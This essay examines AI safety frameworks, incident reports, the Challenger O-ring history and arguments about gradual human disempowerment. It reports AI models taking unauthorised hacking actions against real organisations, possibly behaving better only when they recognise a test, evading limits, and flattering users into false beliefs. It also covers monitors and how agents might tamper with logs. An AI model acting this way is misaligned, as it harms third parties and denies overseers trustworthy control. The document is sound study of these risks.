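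Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause but argued that a pause should last long enough for a company to meet a safety standard, rather than for a fixed period. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* also quotes Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety group Fathom. He thought the effort looked genuine, but that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

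### Comparing a model with its predecessor or its rivals

Some safety reports state when one model's approval extends to the next. When Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, it also listed the conditions under which the same analysis would cover a later model with similar abilities and risks. It compared each later model with Opus 4. Opus 4.1 met the conditions, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, so they needed a new argument.

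The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, used a similar fixed reference. One trigger for a full assessment was a fourfold increase in effective computing power since the last fully assessed model. If the company had compared each model only with its predecessor, five successive models could each have tripled the computing power, a 243-fold increase in total, without setting off that trigger. Under the actual policy, the second model would have set it off, because it had nine times the computing power of the last fully assessed model.

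Outside evaluators also rely on evidence from earlier models. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. It still judged the model probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the trend from earlier models. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on past trends, and ran only a few tests of its own. Relying on trends is reasonable when a model stays on trend, but if a model had jumped ahead, tests that could not find the limit of its abilities might not show how far.

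An apparent improvement can be just as hard to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models realised they were being tested. If they behaved better because they recognised the test, they could look safer than Mythos 5 without being safer in use. The number of runs is also small enough that a model that behaved well in all 43 could still misbehave almost 7% of the time.

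Companies compare their models with rivals' models too. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Meta's 2025 framework reserves its highest threshold for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so whether a model reaches it depends partly on what people could already do with other tools.

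A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what already exists. Companies have a good reason to consider it, because their decision changes the added risk, while no single company controls the total. If ten public models can already help a criminal write convincing scam messages, withholding an eleventh protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits.

The International AI Safety Report, written by a group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, warns that small added risks can accumulate. Suppose several companies take turns releasing models, and each release raises the yearly chance of some disaster by 0.2 percentage points over the best model then available. As in the sorites paradox, each company can truthfully call its addition small, but after 25 releases the yearly chance has risen by five percentage points.

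The defence of marginal risk also assumes that one company's release does not affect what the others do. If the release leads rivals to hurry, or gives them a reason to relax their own safeguards, some of the risk from their later releases results from the first company's decision.

A shared limit on the total would avoid the problem. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has called for limits on how far future systems can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. Such a limit doesn't rise just because a rival has released a stronger model. But the proposal leaves open where the first threshold should be and how to pass it. OpenAI also wants the limits to change as people gain confidence in safety, so their effectiveness would depend largely on the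 basis for that confidence.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 after a long series of approvals in which confidence came partly from earlier approvals. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board, because the rubber rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed.

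The designers had not expected hot gas to damage these rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that the gas had eroded one. They studied the damage, concluded that the ring would have worked even with much more erosion, and accepted the risk. After later flights they found further damage, some of it worse, and judged it against what they had already accepted.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People gradually come to treat a departure from what they expected as normal, because it keeps happening without disaster. In her account, managers mostly followed the safety rules, including formal reviews before each flight, and each decision to accept a departure became part of the case for accepting the next. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

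AI developers could fall into the same pattern without anyone acting in bad faith. In its August report, Anthropic says it has revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objects that the company's framework no longer commits it to slow down or stop on its own if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends that change as necessary for flexibility.

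A revised threshold may well reflect better knowledge, but NASA's engineers also believed they understood the O-rings better after each flight. Outsiders could more easily tell improvement from drift if a company applied both the old and new thresholds to the same model and published the results.

Near misses need similar care. One action that OpenAI's new monitor missed in the July replays was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on one machine if it hadn't timed out. The low severity rating may be fair, since the command could affect only that machine. But the timeout was luck, and a developer who rates near misses by their outcomes will be reassured by most of them.

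The record so far does not show steady drift. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk, and OpenAI stopped training twice at considerable cost. But NASA had also taken the shuttle's O-rings seriously enough to formally restrict launches in 1985, and its managers then waived the restriction for every later flight, including Challenger's last. An important test will therefore be whether OpenAI's new reviews ever delay a model that the company badly wants to release.

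### Reading incident reports

One well-documented incident can refute a general claim, such as a developer's claim that its models always stay within their permissions. To estimate how likely another breach is, or whether later models are getting safer, people also need to know about the occasions when nothing went wrong.

The Challenger launch shows how much those occasions can matter. The night before, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned that the O-rings might not seal in the cold. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings, some of them in warm weather, so the effect of temperature looked unclear. The later inquiry also considered flights without ring damage, and found that rings had been damaged on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. The forecast for the launch was far colder than the temperature on any previous flight.

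For the same reason, the figure of 9 runs out of 43 is more useful than nine separate stories. Counting entries in an incident database is even less useful. For example, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, covers news of a company publishing its own risk assessment.

An incident can also go unnoticed for months. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened in January, but the search missed it and the company found it only in August.

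Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 had come out in February, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on a later model in April. Both used experience with earlier models as evidence before anyone knew about the January incident. When a model is approved by comparison with its predecessor, the approval can be no more reliable than the predecessor's record.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but it relies on Claude to review the 9.2 million records that an automatic filter picked out for a closer look. If Claude tends to overlook the same things when it reviews records as when it acts, its review could miss other serious incidents.

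Even a complete record of what a model did may leave its reasons unclear. In all four incidents, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the real internet. According to Calvin's list in Mowshowitz, Anthropic initially told Congress that such incidents were best explained by the faulty set-up and did not show misaligned goals, then retreated from that claim. The set-up explains how Claude could reach real systems, but doesn't settle whether Claude should have realised they were real, or would have stopped if it had.

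The reports also depend on models leaving evidence behind. Rein says the models in recent incidents left plenty of it in their reasoning and in computer logs, because current systems are still fairly bad at hiding it. He argues that developers should protect the systems that record and display an agent's behaviour as carefully as any other critical security system, since a more capable agent might tamper with them.

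Even with better records, researchers would need better ways to interpret them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on those tests.

Developers could learn more from each incident by testing older models. OpenAI, for instance, could run its earlier models on the tests it built from the July failures, giving them more time and strongly encouraging them to keep trying. If the earlier models also tried to get around their limits, the habit probably existed before the long-running model, and the earlier approvals missed it. If they still stopped and asked the user, the newer model's training probably introduced the problem, and developers could look for the cause there.

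## How acceptable steps could add up to a loss of human influence

When a company reviews a new AI system, it considers how that system will behave, but not what will happen once thousands of companies and government offices have each approved a system and let it take over people's work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and five co-authors argue that people could lose almost all their influence over the economy, the state and culture in this way.

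### Why institutions serve people

People deliberately influence large institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and his co-authors think institutions have stayed in line with people's interests only because they also need people. An economy needs workers, a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create things and pass them on. Institutions therefore have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, even if nobody in charge cares about them.

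In the economy, the process would start with ordinary cost-cutting. An accounting firm that replaces most of its accountants with AI can charge less, and its rivals have to do the same or lose their clients. When earlier machines took over one kind of work, people moved to another, but AI that did nearly all mental work more cheaply would leave them few other kinds of work to move to. Workers also influence what companies produce by spending their wages. If wages fell from 60% of a country's income to 10%, companies would have much less reason to make what workers want. People would also lose their part in business decisions, because a company that waited for a human manager to approve each one would be slower than its rivals.

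People could lose influence over their government even if elections continued. A government that depends on taxes from people's work has a reason to keep them working and to listen to them. That reason would weaken if most of its money came from AI companies. The government would also need fewer officials and soldiers if machines could do their work, and a machine might not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions could come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it.

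Oil-rich states are probably the nearest historical comparison. Many political scientists have argued that governments with large oil revenues are less accountable to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. The comparison is evidence that governments can become less accountable when they depend less on their citizens, and that institutions built beforehand can prevent this. It can't show how strong the effect would be with AI, since even an oil state needs people to run its ministries and army.

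Culture depends on people to invent songs, customs and moral ideas, and to drop many of those that make their lives worse. If AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, and served as companions to many of them, an idea could spread because it held people's attention, whether or not it was good for them.

AI could also make institutions' existing faults worse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a conference version of the argument, that AI may pursue an institution's goals more effectively, including goals that conflict with what people want. For example, a news site that already profits from outrage would get better at provoking it.

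### How the losses could reinforce one another

People who lose one kind of influence often use another to win it back. For example, workers who can't bargain for higher wages can vote for a higher minimum wage. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI could weaken all these kinds of influence at once. Suppose a delivery company replaces its drivers with AI, and the drivers ask their government for protection. By then the company pays a large share of the region's taxes and sponsors much of the local news. The government may decide not to risk upsetting the company, and the company's growing profits will give it still more influence over the next decision.

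Earlier steps would also become harder to undo. Suppose a benefits office replaces staff who cost $20 million a year with AI that costs $5 million. If the AI turns out to treat claimants unfairly, going back would mean finding another $15 million a year, which the government has probably already spent elsewhere. The office would also have to recruit people for a job nobody has trained for in years. A country that went back across its whole economy would fall behind rivals that did not. And people who wanted to reverse the change would need the influence it had taken from them. Kulveit and his co-authors therefore think the loss could become permanent. It could even end in extinction, because people need land, energy and other resources that the economy might put to other uses.

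Christiano had described a similar gradual loss of influence in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected AI to be much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, than at reaching the goals behind them, such as preventing crime. People would notice and patch some of the failures, until the system became too complicated for people to correct. They might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer for a while.

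Christiano described what might happen if developers failed to make AI systems try to do what people want. Kulveit and his co-authors think people could lose influence even if developers succeeded, because each AI could faithfully serve a company or government that no longer needed most people.

### One chain with many decision-makers

This too is a step-by-step argument, but a different decision-maker takes each step. Suppose 1,000 companies can each save $1 million by replacing a department with AI. Each replacement also weakens the bargaining power of everyone in the country, which costs them $1.5 million in total. Each company still gains from its own replacement because it bears almost none of that cost. But if all 1,000 companies do this, they save $1 billion and the population loses $1.5 billion.

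Gandhi could have stopped by refusing the next pill, and the self-torturer by refusing to turn the dial again. A company that foresaw the gradual loss of human influence could not stop it by refusing the next step, because its customers would go to a rival and the loss would continue.

The argument is doubtful where it claims that each step reduces people's influence, because some uses of AI increase it. A tenant might use a chatbot to fight an unlawful eviction, and a small newspaper might use one to search 50,000 leaked documents. The overall effect depends on how these gains compare with the losses, and nobody has a good way to add them up.

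### When one step causes the next

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh 2003) uses the term "slippery slope" for cases where a decision that someone might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make a decision that person opposes. A series of steps in the same direction doesn't meet this definition unless the earlier steps made the later ones more likely. If a country adopts AI tutors one year and AI judges a few years later, it may have adopted both because AI became cheaper and better. In that case, refusing the tutors would not have prevented the adoption of AI judges.

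One of Volokh's mechanisms is that an early step can lower the cost of a later one. In his example, a city considers putting cameras on street lamps. Of its voters, 20% want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. But 30% of each of the last two groups think the cameras cost too much. A plan for cameras with face recognition would get 42% of the vote and fail, while a plan for cameras alone would get 56% and pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, adding face recognition costs little, and 60% vote for it, so the voters who wanted cameras without it have helped bring about the result they most opposed.

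The same thing could happen at the benefits office. It might first install AI to draft decisions for officials to sign, which would require digitising its records and connecting the AI to them. Letting the AI decide by itself would then cost almost nothing. Everyone can tell drafting from deciding, but this does not prevent the office from moving from one to the other, because the people who set the original limit may not be the ones who decide whether to keep it.

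An early step can also change who has political power. Volokh imagines that half of all voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half support it by 75% to 25%. Overall, 47.5% of voters support the ban. If stricter rules for new buyers gradually reduce gun owners to 40% of voters, support rises to 53%, even though neither group has changed its views.

This mechanism fits AI less well. Workers who lose their jobs keep their votes and may become more eager to restrict AI, though they lose the power to strike and their importance as taxpayers. A gradual loss of human influence therefore depends on how much those losses weaken the vote.

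Small steps may also escape notice. Volokh points out that busy voters reasonably ignore minor changes, and that reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh change in a series. NASA's managers at least discussed each damaged seal before accepting it, but most decisions to replace people with AI would never reach a public vote.

Volokh also explains why many feared slides never happen. Suppose 30% of voters want no change, 40% want a moderate change and 30% want a radical one. If everyone prefers the moderate policy to the opposite extreme, the moderates can vote with the radicals to introduce it, then with the voters who wanted no change to block the radical policy. Anyone who predicts a slide has to explain what would break up that second majority.

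### Whether people would push back

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks stories of gradual disempowerment leave out most of politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People form movements, change their minds and fight over new technology, and they react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. He thinks the largest disruption might come from people reacting to very advanced AI before it arrives.

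Whether pushback would be enough depends on when it comes. Let *h* be the share of influence that people still have, starting at 1, and let AI remove an amount *e* each year. People win some of it back. How much depends both on what they have lost, which gives them a reason to act, and on what they have left, which gives them the means:

yearly change in h = 0.2 × h × (1 − h) − e

If *e* is 0.04, influence falls to about 72% and stays there. If *e* is 0.06, it falls to zero in about fifty years, because people can never regain more than 0.05 in a year. When influence reaches 50%, the yearly loss has shrunk from six percentage points to one, so the decline seems to be ending just before it speeds up again. Even with *e* at 0.04, a crisis that pushed influence below 28% would start a decline that people could not stop. The numbers are invented, but they show how Jedlička could be right that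 people will resist while Kulveit and his co-authors are right about the result.

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Gradual Empowerment?*, calls the paper one of the smarter arguments he has seen but is far from convinced. He asks when people were ever in control. The question has some force because nobody chose most of the large changes in modern economies. But the argument assumes only that institutions respond to people to some degree and would respond less if they needed people less.

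Cowen also sees no reason to expect AI systems to collude against people. He thinks Chinese and American AI systems are unlikely to cooperate, and that cheap copies of leading models should spread ownership widely. This is a good objection to a story about an AI conspiracy, but Kulveit and his co-authors explicitly assume no coordinated grab for power. In their account, competition drives the process, and more competitors could speed it up. His point about wide ownership is more relevant, because people who owned productive AI would still have income and some power after losing their jobs. This would help most people only if they owned a meaningful share.

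He also argues that a lone individual already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely gang up on anyone who isn't a criminal. They also protect many people who do no paid work, such as pensioners. Pensioners, though, have votes, savings and working relatives, and most younger voters expect to grow old. Laws that protect everyone might survive after most people were no longer useful to the economy, but no society has ever been in that position, so there is no past experience to test this against.

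Another critic accepts the mechanism but thinks that Kulveit and his co-authors assume too favourable a starting point. The share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most Americans disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. Other political scientists have replied that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on most of those questions. If the critic is right, people would start partway down in the model above. They would have less influence to lose than the argument supposes, but they would also be less likely to notice the loss and resist it.

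### Whether AI advisers would warn people in time

If developers manage to align AI, people could ask it whether they were losing control and what to do about it. In a reply to a comment on his essay, Christiano said that AI which tries to do what people want might help with other problems AI causes.

But a warning is useful only to someone who can act on it. The accounting firm's adviser could correctly predict the entire gradual loss of human influence and still recommend replacing the accountants, because refusing would ruin the firm without changing anything else. Advisers could do more for groups that can act together, for instance by helping governments negotiate a treaty and check that others are complying.

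An assistant that serves one person well can leave another with less power. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an assistant and its user in small artificial worlds with a bystander. When the assistant could intervene directly, the bystander lost power in 96% of the worlds if the assistant tried to infer its user's goal, and in 27% if it aimed to maximise empowerment instead. The percentages are a poor guide to real life, but the difference between them suggests that the assistant's exact objective matters a great deal.

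*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who consults an AI, and measures how well they could still achieve their original goals by their own choices. Under the model's assumptions, this ability shrinks as the advice becomes more influential, even if the person's goals never change. The model also includes the good that a benevolent adviser does, so a person with such an adviser might be better off overall, but they would be in trouble if the adviser later changed.

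The advisers might also be misaligned. In *What failure looks like*, investors end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking their money is having an effect.

### What people already hand over to a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of disempowerment in real use. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using AI to read them so that no person saw users' data without permission. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

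One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest, from none to severe, on three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, leave a moral judgement to the AI, or let the AI make choices that ought to reflect the user's own values. In a severe case, Claude might confirm someone's delusion that the government was plotting against them.

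Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 severe cases of distorted beliefs daily. The rates for the other two kinds were each between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate or severe risk of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

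The team also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they had, on the AI's advice, done something that did not fit their values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking advice often don't return to the chat to say so.

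These figures depend on the AI rater's accuracy. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on the four-level scale. That is a loose standard for counting rare cases, because a rater that rated every moderate case as severe could still meet it.

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe risk a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual, which may be the most important finding for the argument about acceptable steps. In distorted-belief cases, users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. Training on such ratings could therefore add to the push towards flattery described earlier. These risks also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users rated. The team doesn't know why, and the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed.

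Usage data can show how often people defer to AI, on which subjects, and whether they seem to regret it, but not how much influence people have over society. Someone who uses Claude sensibly, with accurate beliefs and their own values, can still lose their job and their bargaining power. Sharma and colleagues suggest that deference to AI could affect human influence through work. Before people compete with AI working alone, they will compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are faster, and their members defer to the AI on questions of value, important work could drift away from what people care about while people are still doing it.

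### Installing alignment and keeping it

*Gradual Disempowerment* rests on the idea that institutions serve people because they need them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, test a similar idea for AI systems with a mathematical model of natural selection, and find that needing people is not enough to make AI systems serve them.

The model has rival families of AI systems. In each cycle of training and deployment, every copy either spends some of its resources on helping people or spends everything on making more copies. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour aligned, whatever the copy is trying to do. Occasionally a failure hits a whole family at once, for example because all its copies share a flaw. People then restore some of the copies and try to favour those that helped them. Families that leave more copies become more common, without the copies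 planning any of this.

Let *p* be the chance of a failure in each cycle, and *c* the share of a copy's resources that helping costs. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*. Let *q* be the family's ability to restore itself, compared with people's ability to restore it. If people do nothing for AI in normal times, selection favours this share of helpful behaviour:

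p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + q)/(2s − 1)

The share is always between 0 and 1. With *p* = 2% and *c* = 10%, it is 20% if people always choose correctly and the AI can't restore itself. It falls to about 8% if people choose correctly 90% of the time, and to zero if they do so less than about 86% of the time. If people always choose correctly but the AI can restore itself a fifth as well as people can, almost no helpful behaviour remains.

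Accuracy matters so much because the families compete. If helping people makes them richer, and people then support every AI system equally, families that never helped get the same benefit without giving anything up. Helping survives only if it brings a family something its rivals don't get. In the model, the most reliable way to sustain helping is to reward helpful copies in normal times as well. If the extra reward is at least as large as what a copy gives up by helping, selection favours copies that always help.

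People can also impose alignment by refusing to deploy systems that fail a test. In the model, this works while the restrictions last, but the helpful behaviour then gradually disappears unless people keep rewarding it. Penalties that are too weak don't change behaviour, and very strong ones can favour systems that merely look helpful or evade control. People may also stop trying to tell helpful systems from selfish ones, because whoever does so bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit.

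Even if alignment lasts, AI might not benefit people overall. If only 20% of AI activity helps people and the rest harms them, the help has to be more than four times as strong as the harm to outweigh it. People have some protection if AI depends on them, because AI that can't restore itself would weaken as they declined. In the model, such AI can't drive people to extinction.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that copies inherit their behaviour and act independently of one another, that failures occur at random, and that all selfish activity harms people. The model also measures success by the number of people, so a large population with no influence would count as a success. The model can show which conditions would make helpful behaviour last, but nobody has measured *p*, *c* or *s* for real AI systems.

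### What could stop the slide

Kulveit and his co-authors suggest tracking how much of the economy and of public decision-making still depends on people, taxing income from AI, and requiring human control of important decisions. Governments would need to compare each year with a fixed starting point, as with AI models.

Firm legal limits could slow or stop the loss of human influence. Volokh points out that they can also make moderate steps easier to accept. Voters who trusted a constitutional ban on face recognition could support street cameras without worrying that the cameras would lead to it. Similarly, a country that guaranteed every claimant a decision by a human official could let AI draft those decisions at less risk. The guarantee would last only as long as people had the power to defend it, so they would need to adopt it early.

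Lo and Zhao's results suggest that a one-off rule would be less reliable than an arrangement that keeps rewarding institutions for serving people. For example, a constitution could cap a government's budget at a fixed multiple of the typical household's income. Even if AI did most of the work, the government could then spend more only if ordinary people became richer.
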